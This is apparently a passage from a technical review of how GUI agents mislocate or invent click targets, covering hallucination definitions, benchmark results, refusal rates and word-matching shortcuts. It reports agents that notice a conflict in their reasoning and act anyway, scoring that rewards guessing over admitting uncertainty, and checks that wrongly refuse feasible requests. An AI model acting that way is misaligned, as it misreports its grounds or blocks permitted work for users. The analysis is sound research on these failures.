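In words, the agent prefers *a* to the best action it could have chosen on the same information, and *a* is worse by more than a set tolerance, δ.

Suppose an agent has to delete a draft email. If the reward is 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise, *Q* is the chance of success. Say that chance is 0.95 after clicking the bin icon and 0.80 after clicking the "Drafts" folder, because the agent can still recover. If the agent gives "Drafts" a probability of 0.6 and the bin 0.3, it ranks the worse action higher, and the loss is 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15. Clicking "Drafts" is then a hallucination if the tolerance is 0.1, but not if it is 0.2.

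If an agent gives the bin a higher probability than "Drafts" but clicks "Drafts" because its output is partly random, the first condition is not met, so the click is not a hallucination at either tolerance. Jin and colleagues describe hallucinated actions as overconfident, but their formula requires only that the agent give the wrong action a higher probability than the best one. An agent that gives the wrong action a probability of 0.02 and the best one 0.01 meets that requirement.

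Because both conditions use only what the agent knows, the definition doesn't count errors caused by information hidden from the agent. For example, an agent looking for "Archive" might see two identical three-dot menus, with nothing on the screen or in the history to indicate which one contains it, and open the wrong one. The page's code shows which menu is correct, so a dataset built with that code could mark the click as an error. But given what the agent knows, the two menus have the same expected reward, so the difference in *Q* is zero and the click isn't a hallucination.

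The same argument works in general. Let *J*(screen) be the highest expected reward for any agent that has only the instruction, the screenshots and the history, and *J*(oracle) the reward of an ideal agent that also has hidden information, such as the page's code. Then

*J*(screen) ≤ *J*(oracle).

An agent that has the same information in two situations has to respond to both in the same way. If the situations call for different actions, it can't choose correctly in both, so its limit can fall below the oracle's. Jin and colleagues compare an agent with its own limit, so they don't count the gap between that limit and the oracle's against it.

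Nobody can calculate *Q* for a real app, so human experts with the same information as the agent stand in for the best possible agent. The experts can also accept clicks that a test based on one bounding box marks as wrong. For example, a menu row may have an icon and a text label that open the same page, while the dataset has a box only for the label.

The formula and the eight types are not fully consistent. A click that narrowly misses its target and lands on blank pixels often changes nothing, and the agent can click again, so the loss may be within the tolerance δ. Under the labelling rules, the click is still a relation error. Jin and colleagues don't set a value for δ, so the conflict remains unresolved.

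### Four clicks on one screen

Suppose a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has the same gear at the top right and, beside it, a wrench icon for developer tools whose box runs from (1760, 20) to (1800, 60). The rest of the screen is blank. The agent gets the instruction "open the settings" three times and "press Download invoice" once. Each time, it writes that it will click "the settings icon" or "the Download invoice button". The threshold τ is again 10 pixels.

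| Instruction and click | Plain term | Tao and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings, (1836, 40) | Near miss | Biased | No category, but lowers localization accuracy | Relation |
| Settings, (1780, 40) | Wrong-element click | Misleading | Confusion | Attribute, relation or context |
| Settings, (900, 600) | Stray click | Confusion | No category, but lowers localization accuracy | Relation |
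| Download invoice, (900, 600) | Invented-element click | No category | Fabricated | Existence |

The last two clicks have the same coordinates and differ only in the instruction.

Jin and colleagues' labels depend heavily on the agent's written reasoning, as the click on the wrench shows. The agent's phrase "the settings icon" fits three explanations: it mistook the wrench for the settings icon, put the click in the wrong place, or did something other than what it wrote. If it had correctly described a gear, the labelling rules would exclude the first explanation. If it had written that the wrench opens the settings, attribute would be the obvious label. When an agent outputs only coordinates, these clues are missing, and the click for the missing invoice button couldn't get the existence label either.

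### Is every wrong click a hallucination?

Under Tao and colleagues' definition, the hallucination rate is 100% minus accuracy. An obvious objection is that this makes "hallucination" mean nothing more than "error", and calling a four-pixel miss a hallucination makes it sound stranger than it is.

Some researchers use narrower terms. *SHIELDA* (2025) uses "misclick" when an agent picks a neighbouring or similar button although the right one is present. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) calls a miss a "grounding error" only if the agent's reasoning shows that it intended the right target. If the agent intended a different target, the paper attributes the miss to a misreading of the screen or a misunderstanding of the task.

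The meaning of "hallucination" had already broadened before anyone applied the word to clicks. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace its use from machine translations unrelated to the source text, to unsupported statements in summaries, to false statements in general, and then to the actions of agents. They propose that an output contains a hallucination if at least one claim it expresses is false in a stated reference world. They want to keep hallucination separate from other failures, such as bad planning.

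For a GUI agent, the natural reference world is the screen. An agent that says "I'll click the Download invoice button at the top right" makes a false claim if there is no such button. If it says "I'll click the gear" and clicks four pixels to the left of a gear that is there, it has missed, but it has said nothing false about what is on the screen. Someone could, however, read the click's coordinates as a claim that the gear covers that pixel, and then every miss would be a hallucination. Liu and colleagues let the test designer decide which claims an output expresses, so their definition separates hallucinations from missed clicks only if the designer rejects that reading.

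The problem is smaller for agents that choose from a numbered list of screen elements. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) describes the phone agent AppAgent trying to tap element 70 when only 66 elements had been detected. The attempt caused an error, whereas any coordinates within the screen produce a valid click.

There is a case for using the term broadly. A user whose agent presses the wrong button has the same problem whatever the cause, and Tao and colleagues' classes still separate near misses from worse errors. HalluClear's definition also excludes unavoidable errors and valid alternatives, but it is still closer to "avoidable mistake" and includes ignoring an instruction after reading the screen correctly.

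A near miss is an error of position and need not be called a hallucination. The same is true of a stray click, unless the agent's reasoning shows a false claim behind it. Coordinates alone can't show whether a click on the wrong element involved such a claim. Clicks on invented elements are the strongest candidates for the term, but even there the evidence varies. GUI-HalluBench's standard prompt tells the model to output only coordinates, so a model has to break the format to refuse. A click under that prompt is therefore weaker evidence of a false claim than a sentence describing the missing button. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence too, because agents sometimes write one thing and do another.

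Hallucination rates from different papers are therefore not comparable unless the papers count the same kinds of click.

### Hallucinations and shortcuts

A hallucination is a false claim about the screen, while a shortcut is a way of reaching an answer, which may be correct. An agent that clicks "Drafts" because the label matches a word in the instruction is using a shortcut, whether it was told to open the drafts, which makes the click correct, or to delete a draft, which makes it wrong. The wrong click is also a hallucination only if the agent mistook the folder for a delete button.

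A shortcut can lead to a hallucination. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from 2025, had to return to the previous screen and clicked a "back arrow" in the empty bottom-left corner. They attribute the error to the model's prior expectations. Many Android phones do have a back button in that corner, so the model may have relied on a familiar position instead of the image. A model could also hallucinate without a shortcut, for example by misreading a blurry icon.

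Invented-element clicks and shortcuts need different tests. If a researcher knows that an element is missing, a single click meant for it is enough to establish an invented-element click. Establishing a shortcut takes a comparison, such as a contrastive pair, because a single click, even a wrong one, could have other causes.

Jin and colleagues had to guard against a shortcut in their own judges. Each judge received both the agent's action and the dataset's reference action, so it could often answer correctly by checking whether the two matched, without using the screenshot. The researchers therefore kept cases where the agent's action was valid but differed from the reference. A judge that only compared the two actions would get these cases wrong.

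## How often do models click on elements that do not exist?

When an instruction names something that isn't on the screen, models often click anyway. In published tests, they fail to refuse between 28% and 100% of such requests, and a model can do well on one test and badly on another. The rate depends heavily on how closely the missing element resembles something that is there, and on whether the prompt gives the model a way to refuse. These rates cover only requests for missing elements, and none of the tests measures how often such requests occur in everyday use.

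### What GUI-HalluBench tests

To build GUI-HalluBench, Zhang and colleagues started with about 5,000 screens. The English ones came from two datasets, ScreenSpot and AMEX, and the researchers collected the Chinese ones themselves from popular apps in areas such as transport and healthcare. Software detected the icons and read the text, a multimodal model checked the results, and people corrected the remaining errors. This produced a list of the elements on each screen, which the researchers needed to tell whether an element was missing.

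GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Qwen3-Max then picked suitable screens and proposed test items. For a missing element, they were instructed to suggest something that fits the screen's theme but isn't on the list. An annotator chose among the proposals without knowing which model wrote each one, and three more people checked the label. They were unanimous 96.7% of the time. The final set has 1,000 English and 1,000 Chinese items.

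The missing elements are therefore closer to POPE's adversarial questions, which ask about likely objects, than to its random ones. For a phone's control centre, the models proposed a dark-mode switch, a "security lock" and a battery saver. The annotator chose the security lock. This item is doubtful because the screen did have a lock icon, apparently for screen rotation. A model that clicks that icon is marked as having invented an element, although it may only have confused two kinds of lock.

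In 60% of the items, the target element is missing. Zhang and colleagues justify this share by saying that missing elements are more common in practice than confusable targets, but they give no data to support this.

They tested models that date mostly from 2024 and 2025. The table gives the results on English screens.

| Model | Kind | Confusable targets located (%) | Missing elements refused (%) |
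|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 (Project Mariner) | General | 50.7 | 71.6 |
| GPT-4o | General | 47.2 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 62.2 | 67.8 |
| Claude Computer Use | General | 48.1 | 66.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | General | 58.5 | 64.0 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | GUI specialist | 66.0 | 62.5 |
| GUI-Actor-7B | GUI specialist | 64.9 | 62.5 |
| JEDI-7B | GUI specialist | 63.3 | 43.5 |
| UI-TARS-7B | GUI specialist | 50.8 | 41.1 |
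| Aguvis-7B | GUI specialist | 48.2 | 38.3 |
| UGround-7B | GUI specialist | 55.7 | 38.0 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | GUI specialist | 45.0 | 34.7 |
| CogAgent-9B | GUI specialist | 43.4 | 33.6 |
| SeeClick-9.6B | GUI specialist | 38.3 | 25.1 |

GPT-4o failed to refuse 30.6% of requests involving missing elements, JEDI-7B 56.5% and SeeClick 74.9%. Every model's rate on Chinese screens was within six points of its rate on English ones. With about 600 English items of this kind, GPT-4o's rate has a margin of error of nearly four points, so the ranking of the general models is unreliable. The 19-point gap between GUI-Owl and JEDI is far too large to be due to chance. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 were also used to help write the test, which could have made it easier or harder for them.

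Zhang and colleagues compare models by the average of their scores for locating and refusing in both languages. A program that always answered "no such icon" would average 50%, higher than six of the nine specialist models. The benchmark also doesn't score how often models refuse when the element is there. Some of GPT-4o's failures on confusable targets could be refusals of this kind. If so, a general tendency to refuse would explain part of its lead.

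### Were the models allowed to refuse?

A program identifies refusals by searching for phrases such as "not found", and a language model judges the unclear cases. But the standard prompt allows only coordinates as an answer, and neither the paper nor its supplement includes a prompt that permits refusals. In the paper's illustrations, the correct response to a request for a missing bus-ticket icon is "No such icon", which the standard prompt doesn't allow.

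If the researchers used that prompt throughout, the rejection rate depends on a model's ability both to detect that the element is missing and to depart from the required format. A model that follows instructions closely might detect the problem and still return coordinates.

Specialist models may have more trouble with the answer format, and may be unable to write a refusal even if they detect that an element is missing. Zhang and colleagues left out the parsing scores of SeeClick, Aguvis and UGround because training on a narrow set of tasks had limited these models' ability to follow other instructions.

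A prompt can easily allow the model to refuse. *VenusBench-GD* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 6,166 items, including 900 requests for missing elements. Its prompt tells the model to answer [−1, −1] if the task is infeasible. *T2T Technical Report* (2026) describes grounding prompts in which the model states whether the target is present before giving its position. In *LookAgain* (2026), the agent has a tool for reporting that an instruction is not applicable.

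### Does poor parsing cause invented-element clicks?

Zhang and colleagues argue that models hallucinate because they parse screens badly. Parsing means listing all the elements of a screen with their meaning and position. Their main evidence is a rank correlation of 0.88 between the models' average parsing scores and average hallucination scores. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

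The link is much weaker for missing elements. On English screens, the parsing average correlated at 0.75 with locating confusable targets, but only at 0.51 with refusing missing ones. Even the 0.51 figure overstates the link. It matches the published scores when the ranking includes two models that the researchers had trained on both parsing and hallucination examples. Across the other 11 models, the correlation is 0.33.

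GPT-4o is the clearest exception. It correctly boxed only 10.2% of the elements on English screens, and only 4.3% of the boxes it drew matched a real element, yet it refused 69.4% of requests for missing elements. CogAgent scored higher on both parsing measures (19.4% and 15.8%) but refused 33.6% of those requests.

The scoring partly explains this, because a box counts only if it overlaps the true one closely enough. A model can identify what is on a screen without being able to draw accurate boxes around it, and it doesn't need the boxes to detect that there is no battery saver. The correlation could also have a common cause, since training on a narrow set of tasks might weaken both the ability to list elements and the ability to refuse.

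A better test would change how a model parses the screen and check whether its refusals change too. The closest the paper comes is a prompt to list all the elements first, which raised refusals on English screens by at most 2.5 points. The paper claims that parsing errors lead to hallucinations, but the abstract on the conference website, titled *Exposing and Evaluating Hallucinations for GUI Grounding*, uses the safer wording that they are "closely tied" to hallucinations.

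### Why do many specialists refuse less?

Training data offers an obvious explanation for models such as UGround, which learned only from elements that were on the screen.

JEDI doesn't fit this explanation well. Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained it on more than 2.6 million examples of instructions that didn't match the screenshot, and report in *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* that it still rarely refused.

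Their test, OSWorld-G, has 564 items on desktop screenshots taken from earlier agents' attempts at computer tasks. In 54 of them, the instruction can't be carried out, for example because it says to open Firefox and there is no sign of Firefox on the screen. Such an instruction can come from a person, or from a planning model that has itself hallucinated the icon. Kwak, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *MEGA-GUI*, list the published refusal rates on these 54 items:

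- **Gemini 2.5 Pro:** 38.9%, or 21 items
- **Seed1.5-VL:** 18.5%, or 10 items
- **JEDI and OS-Atlas-7B:** 7.4%, or 4 items
- **UGround and Aguvis:** none

The refusal examples from Xie and colleagues may have had so little effect because they paired existing instructions with unrelated screenshots. An instruction about a spreadsheet cell is out of place on a picture of a music player, so a model can learn to refuse when the topic is wrong. That shortcut doesn't help with a request for Firefox on a desktop that shows only other programs. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the POPE results, where InstructBLIP accepted absent objects far more often when they were likely to appear in the scene than when they were chosen at random.

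GUI-HalluBench and OSWorld-G give very different results for some of the same model families. UGround and Aguvis refused about 38% of requests for missing elements on GUI-HalluBench and none on OSWorld-G. For OS-Atlas, the rates were 34.7% and 7.4%. The samples are large enough to rule out chance, although the model versions may differ. UGround's 38% is the more surprising of its two results, given how it was trained. The way GUI-HalluBench scores unusual outputs may account for part of that figure.

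Specialisation doesn't have to remove the ability to refuse, since GUI-Owl and GUI-Actor came within two points of InternVL3.5-8B on GUI-HalluBench.

### What does refusing cost?

Refusals are useful only if the model doesn't also turn down valid requests. Kwak and colleagues measured correct refusals on the 54 infeasible items in OSWorld-G and mistaken refusals on the 510 feasible ones. Before their system looks for an element, Gemini 2.5 Pro uses the screenshot to decide whether the instruction can be carried out. The researchers tried several versions of this check.

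| Version of the check | Infeasible requests refused (%) | Feasible requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, without reasoning | 68.5 | 6.3 |
| Reasoning first | 72.2 | 9.9 |
| Reasoning first, accepting if anything suggests the request is feasible | 68.5 | 3.3 |
| Reasoning first, screenshot enlarged two times | 78.0 | 5.3 |
| Reasoning first, screenshot enlarged three times | 74.1 | 6.9 |

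All five versions did much better than the 38.9% reported for the same model without a separate check. Kwak and colleagues credit the model's reasoning before the decision, but their results don't support this, because the version without reasoning also refused 68.5%. Most of the gain seems to come from asking about feasibility as a separate question, though differences in the prompts and procedures could also contribute. Reasoning combined with the lenient rule did roughly halve the false refusals.

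Kwak and colleagues chose the lenient version to avoid annoying users. It refused 37 of the 54 infeasible requests (68.5%) and about 17 of the feasible ones. With so few infeasible requests, the true refusal rate for them could plausibly be from about 56% to 81%, so it is uncertain which version is best.

Whether those rates are acceptable depends on how common missing elements are. If 10 of 1,000 instructions asked for something that isn't there, the check would catch about 7 of them and wrongly refuse about 33 of the other 990, so more than four in five refusals would be mistakes. On OSWorld-G, where almost a tenth of the items are infeasible, fewer than a third of refusals are mistakes.

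### Do agents stop when the instruction conflicts with the screen?

A grounding model may click on a missing element because its prompt asks only for a position. That explanation doesn't apply to a full agent that has an action for ending the task. Huang, Ju and colleagues gave ten models such an action in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (September 2026).

Kimi-K2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote valid instructions from three datasets of Android tasks so that they couldn't be followed, and people checked the results. Some of the rewritten instructions contradict themselves, such as one to click the BBC News icon to send an email. Others contradict the screen, such as a request for a red icon when the icon is blue, or for an item under $500 when the only one costs $842.03. The test set has 1,800 ordinary instructions, 822 that contradict themselves and 874 that contradict the screen.

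To succeed on a conflicting instruction, an agent has to end the task and report failure. Huang and colleagues also accepted refusals that some agents gave in words. They then repeated the test with an added instruction to check that every request was logical and consistent with the screen.

| Model | Ordinary instructions carried out (%) | Stopped when the screen conflicted (%) | Stopped after being told to check (%) |
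|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.22 | 13.16 | 42.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.70 | 11.50 | 42.16 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.39 | 7.44 | 36.61 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75.00 | 6.64 | 28.38 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.61 | 5.03 | 23.57 |
| GLM-4.5V | 74.20 | 4.40 | 22.67 |
| OS-Atlas-Base-7B | 60.00 | 2.63 | 6.98 |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 74.61 | 1.95 | 4.00 |
| GPT-5 | 76.22 | 1.14 | 48.40 |
| AgentCPM-GUI | 84.22 | 0.23 | 0.80 |

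Without the reminder, the models stopped on an average of 5.4% of the instructions that conflicted with the screen. GPT-5 stopped on about 1% without the reminder and 48% with it, and its success on ordinary instructions didn't change. It could evidently recognise many of these conflicts but rarely stopped unless reminded. A low refusal rate under one prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model can't recognise conflicts.

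The specialists again look worse, but mainly when the prompt tells them to check the request. UI-Venus and AgentCPM-GUI hardly improved with that prompt, and OS-Atlas also lost 5.6 points on ordinary instructions. Huang and colleagues found that some agents never examined whether the request made sense, while others mentioned the conflict in their reasoning and then acted anyway.

The test exaggerates the problem by counting some reasonable actions as failures. If someone asks for "the red Aqua Mail app icon" and the only Aqua Mail icon is blue, clicking the blue one is probably what they want. Scrolling down to look for a missing item can also be sensible on a phone.

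Huang and colleagues also report how often agents performed the type of action that the original, valid instruction required. GPT-5 did so on 74.37% of the instructions that conflicted with the screen. The measure ignores where the agent clicked, so it doesn't distinguish a click on an existing element from a click on empty space. Many of these errors may therefore not be clicks on nonexistent elements in the narrow sense.

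For VenusBench-GD, Zhou and colleagues altered a detail in valid instructions, such as the target's text, position or appearance, so that they described elements that don't exist. When Huang and colleagues ran these items, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 19.24%, Qwen3-VL-32B refused 12.79%, and the specialist model UI-TARS-1.5-7B refused 26.81%. Qwen3-VL-8B had refused 67.8% on GUI-HalluBench's English screens. Models seem more likely to click when a description is almost right than when it refers to a plausible but separate element, although differences in prompts and scoring could also contribute to the gap.

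None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra. The newest closed model they tested was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the rates may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

### Why does clicking pay?

On a test where every target is present, a refusal always scores zero, while a click scores one if it hits and zero if it misses. A model therefore never scores lower by clicking than by refusing, even when it can barely locate the element. Kwak and colleagues switched off their feasibility check for ScreenSpot-Pro because every item in that benchmark has a valid target.

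A penalty for false clicks changes this. Suppose a hit earns 1 point, a false click costs *c* points and a refusal earns 0. If the chance of a hit is *p*, the expected score of a click is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *c*.

This is above zero only when

*p* > *c* ÷ (1 + *c*).

Suppose an agent has to press "Download invoice" and has a 70% chance of hitting the right button. The other 30% covers both bad aim and the possibility that the button does not exist. A hit earns 1 point and a refusal earns 0, so without a penalty for false clicks, a click earns 0.7 points on average. If a false click loses 1 point, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the agent should still click. If a false click loses 4 points, the average is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, and the agent should refuse. At that penalty, it should click only when its chance of a hit is above 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. To apply this rule, the agent needs a well-calibrated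 estimate of that chance.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that when a test gives "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty. The same reasoning applies to training that rewards only clicks on the correct element. This could explain why models click too readily, but it doesn't prove that such training is the cause. JEDI rarely refused even though it was trained on millions of refusal examples.

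Adding a few infeasible items to a test creates only a weak incentive to refuse. On OSWorld-G, a model that never refuses loses at most 54 of 564 items, or 9.6 percentage points. Kwak and colleagues' lenient check gained 37 correct refusals and lost at most 17 correct clicks, for a net gain of at least 20 items. With the screenshot enlarged 2×, the check gained about 42 refusals and lost at most 27 clicks, for a net gain of at least about 15.

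A penalty for false clicks can reverse that order. The version with the enlarged screenshot prevented about five more false clicks than the lenient one, but it also refused about ten more valid requests. Each prevented false click adds 1 + *c* points, and each false refusal loses at most 1, so the version with the enlarged screenshot is certain to score higher if *c* is above 1. A realistic value of *c* depends on what the click could hit. A click on a blank part of the page usually does nothing, but a click on "Delete account" may be impossible to undo.

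## What shortcuts do models take in choosing an element?

Shortcuts are as easy to miss on screens as on photographs. Suppose a test has 1,272 items, and in 95% of them the right element is the only one whose label shares a word with the instruction. A model that only matches words will score 95%, and its 64 errors will look like ordinary mistakes.

Four shortcuts come up in research on GUI agents, and each calls for a different test.

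| Shortcut | Example of an error | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a word | Clicking the "Drafts" folder to delete a draft | Rename the folder and see whether the click moves |
| Expecting the usual place | Clicking the top right corner to close a window whose X is at the top left | Move the X, or take the screenshot away |
| Preferring a familiar icon | Clicking a gear labelled "Developer tools" to open the settings | Swap the icons but keep their labels and positions |
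| Following salient content | Clicking "Download now" on a banner while shopping for a keyboard | Show the same page with and without the banner |

Researchers have run versions of some of these tests. For other shortcuts, they have only found errors that look like the shortcut.

### Matching a word in the instruction

Training can encourage models to match words. For example, UGround's training descriptions often reused the target element's text or label. A model can do well on such examples by finding the same word on the screen, without learning what the element does.

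A model may choose an element because its label shares a word with the instruction. Meng, Dai and colleagues (2024) described this problem early on in *VGA* and called it "word-to-image coincidences". In their example, a user wants to "start painting", and the screen has buttons labelled "start now" and "drawing". A model may choose "start now" because of the word "start", although "drawing" does what the user wants. Meng and colleagues blame the language model inside these systems, which learned its habits from text alone, and training data that covers text and position more than icons.

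The diagnosis is plausible, but it rests on examples. To correct the problem, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model on 63,800 training examples, written so that most answers about an element mention its shape, colour or position. On 44 questions about 22 phone screens, with answers graded by ChatGPT, the model's score rose from 53.5 to 90.8, compared with 80.8 for GPT-4o. The test has no separate score for questions with a misleading label, so it can't show whether the trained model matched words less often.

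*GUI-JEPA* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how well a model can choose elements from text alone. It describes a small Android agent that takes a list of elements from the accessibility tree, gives each one two scores, and picks the element or general action with the highest total. The first score depends on the screenshot and the type and position of the action. The second comes from a text matcher, a 33-million-parameter network that compares the instruction with the element's text and never receives the image.

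On AndroidControl, a dataset of recorded phone tasks, the agent chose the right action in 84.1% of steps when the instruction described the step and 61.0% when it gave only the overall goal. A Qwen2.5-VL-7B model fine-tuned and tested with the same inputs scored 91.0% and 70.9%.

Wang and colleagues say the agent's choice among clickable elements depends mostly on the text matcher, and some of their other results are consistent with this. Clicks make up 63% of the steps, so even if the agent got every other action right, it must have got about 75% of clicks right to reach 84.1% overall. Two pilot versions without the matcher found only 35% and 47% of click targets on the same kind of instruction. The pilots differed in other ways too, so the matcher may not account for the whole gap. The visual score also has some effect. When the researchers scrambled its action information among candidates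 of the same type, the agent lost about 5 points on clicks with goal-level instructions.

These results are better evidence about the test than about other models. Many of AndroidControl's step instructions evidently name the target closely enough for a text comparison to find it. GUI-JEPA relies on text because it was designed with a text matcher, and a model that works from pixels may solve the same steps differently. The matcher also has an advantage because the accessibility tree can supply a name for an icon that has no visible text. It may also have learned that "painting" is related to "drawing", so its success may not come entirely from literal word matching.

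### Describing one element in several ways

A model that depends on one cue should fail when an equally valid description leaves that cue out. *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?* (Jandial, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 desktop screenshots, mostly of Windows programs, with one target on each. GPT-4.1 wrote 1,712 descriptions, about 17 per target, and people reviewed them. For example, "the Omega symbol in the Insert ribbon" and "the omega button to the immediate right of Equation" might describe the same button. The researchers favoured targets that are easy to confuse with other elements, so the error rates are probably higher than on ordinary screens.

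Besides counting clicks outside the target's box, they measured how far a model's clicks spread when only the description changed. If *c*₁ to *c*ₖ are the clicks for *K* descriptions and *m* is their average position, then

spread = average distance from each click to *m* ÷ diagonal of the target's box.

Suppose three descriptions of the gear icon lead to clicks at its centre, (1860, 40), and a fourth leads to a click on the wrench at (1780, 40). The average position is (1840, 40), and the clicks are 20, 20, 20 and 60 pixels from it, a mean distance of 30. Dividing that by the diagonal of the gear's box, about 57 pixels, gives a spread of 0.53. A model that clicked the wrench all four times would have a spread of zero. The spread therefore measures consistency, while the error rate better measures whether a model found the target.

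| Model | Errors with varied descriptions (%) | Errors with reworded clear instructions (%) | ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 13.5 | 3.0 | 36.6 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 20.6 | 2.5 | 61.6 |
| UGround-V1-7B | 22.6 | 1.3 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 28.4 | 2.7 | 47.6 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 30.0 | 1.3 | 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.2 | 4.8 | 27.6 |
| ShowUI-2B | 47.2 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
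| JEDI-7B | 77.4 | 7.6 | 39.5 |

For the middle column, the researchers took the clearest instructions and added spelling mistakes, replaced words with synonyms, or paraphrased them. Most models still made very few errors, which is evidence that they don't depend on matching exact words. It is weak evidence against subtler forms of word matching, because a clear instruction often gives both the target's appearance and its position, so a model that loses one word still has other cues. The two error columns also use different instructions, so the gap between them doesn't measure only the effect of changing the description.

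Models made the most errors when a description gave only an element's position. This could mean that they rely on names and appearance, or that they are bad at spatial relations.

JEDI-7B missed more than three quarters of the varied descriptions, even though it beats UGround on ScreenSpot-Pro. A coordinate conversion error can't explain this, because it hit 92% of targets when the instructions were clear.

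Jandial and colleagues also used a program to search for valid descriptions that made UGround fail. Operator failed on 12.5% of these and JEDI-7B on 75%. Since Operator could follow most of the descriptions, they were evidently usable. The models also seem to fail on different descriptions.

### Changing only the spatial relation

Contrastive pairs can help distinguish a poor grasp of spatial relations from a fixed preference for one element. Jahin and Parvez (2026), in *GUI-PRIMITIVES*, built 994 items in 497 pairs. Both items in a pair use the same screenshot and the same anchor, a named element that the instruction uses as a landmark, and only the relation is meant to change. In one pair, the target is the icon to the right of the "break debugger" icon in one item and the icon to its left in the other. A model that always clicks the more eye-catching of the two candidates gets one item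 right and the other wrong.

Each of seven relations has 142 items. The screenshots for 290 items come from real desktop applications, and a program drew the screenshots for the other 704. The control is imperfect because the two instructions in 253 pairs also differ in details such as the verb.

The researchers tested 19 models, using the versions of the closed models available in May 2026. These are the scores for 12 of the 19 on all items and on 185 items that human annotators checked.

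| Model | All items (%) | Checked items (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.3 | 32.4 |
| GPT-5 | 26.5 | 29.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.9 | 24.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.0 | 24.9 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 13.4 | 15.7 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 10.1 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.6 | 10.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 9.5 | 9.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.8 | 7.6 |
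| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 1.2 | 0.5 |

People got 96.9% of the checked items right, but their task was easier because they chose between two candidates marked with boxes, while the models had to produce coordinates on an unmarked screenshot. A fairer comparison counts only the model clicks that landed on one of the two candidates. Of these, Claude Opus 4.7 got 60 of 62 right and GPT-5 got 54 of 57, about as good as the human result. But each model clicked on a candidate in only about a third of the items.

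The results for all 19 models together show the same problem.

| Relation | Clicks outside both candidates (%) | Right candidate, when the click hit one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 83.2 | 90 |
| Above or below | 79.2 | 90 |
| Nearest or farthest | 92.4 | 89 |
| First or second in a list | 60.3 | 82 |
| Same row or same column | 92.5 | 73 |
| Visible or hidden | 88.1 | 55 |
| Inside or outside | 91.9 | 55 |

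The two scores of 55% are statistically no better than guessing, and both come only from computer-drawn screens. The 73% is also unreliable, because it falls to 53% when clicks near a candidate are also counted. For the other four relations, the models mostly followed the relation word when they reached a candidate. A fixed preference for one of the two candidates therefore can't explain most of the errors.

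Some of the models' wrong clicks may be aimed at the anchor, the element that the instruction names. Jahin and Parvez found that 28% of the relevant failures by Claude Opus 4.7, and 21% of those by GPT-5, landed on or close to the anchor. A word-matching model would make this error. Told to click the icon to the right of "Save", it would find "Save" and click there. But the count includes any miss that lands within one diagonal of the anchor's box, and the correct element is often next to the anchor, so some of these clicks may have been aimed at the correct element and fallen short.

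In another kind of failure, the model clicks almost the same point for both instructions in a pair, as if the relation word weren't there. This happened in 37% of failed pairs for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 25% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 24% for GPT-5. Two clicks count as almost the same if the distance between them is less than 10% of the screen's shorter side, or 108 pixels on a 1,920 by 1,080 screen. In about a quarter of the pairs, the two candidates would be less than 90 pixels apart on such a screen, so a model could respond to the relation word and still be counted as failing this way.

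A cleaner test of word matching would change the labels themselves. Jahin and Parvez propose replacing all the text on a screen with random letters of the same length, but they haven't run this test. For models that work from screenshots, the only evidence of word matching so far is errors that it would explain.

Across ten models, scores on GUI-Primitives and ScreenSpot-Pro had a rank correlation of 0.74, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.98 because there were so few models. The scores may correlate simply because both tests require accurate clicking, since most errors on GUI-Primitives are clicks that land on neither candidate. The correlation therefore doesn't show that understanding spatial relations makes a model better at clicking.

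### What visible marks change

If models mainly struggle to reach a candidate, marking the candidates should help a lot. Jahin and Parvez drew a numbered mark on each of the two candidates, a form of Set-of-Mark, and asked the model to answer with a number instead of coordinates.

| Model | Without marks (%) | With marks (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30 | 87 | 57.1 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 10 | 52 | 42.1 |
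| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22 | 57 | 35.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31 | 40 | 9.2 |

With the marks, a model that guesses between the two numbers scores 50%. After the usual correction for guessing, (score − 50) ÷ (100 − 50), GPT-5 scores 74%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 14% and OS-Atlas 4%. GPT-5 evidently identified most of the relations but had trouble converting them into coordinates. The marks may have helped OS-Atlas only by narrowing the choice to two options.

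Jahin and Parvez suggest that Claude Opus 4.7 already handles the unmarked screen in the way the marks encourage, but then it shouldn't score below chance. A problem with the format of its answers seems more likely, although its gain also wasn't statistically significant.

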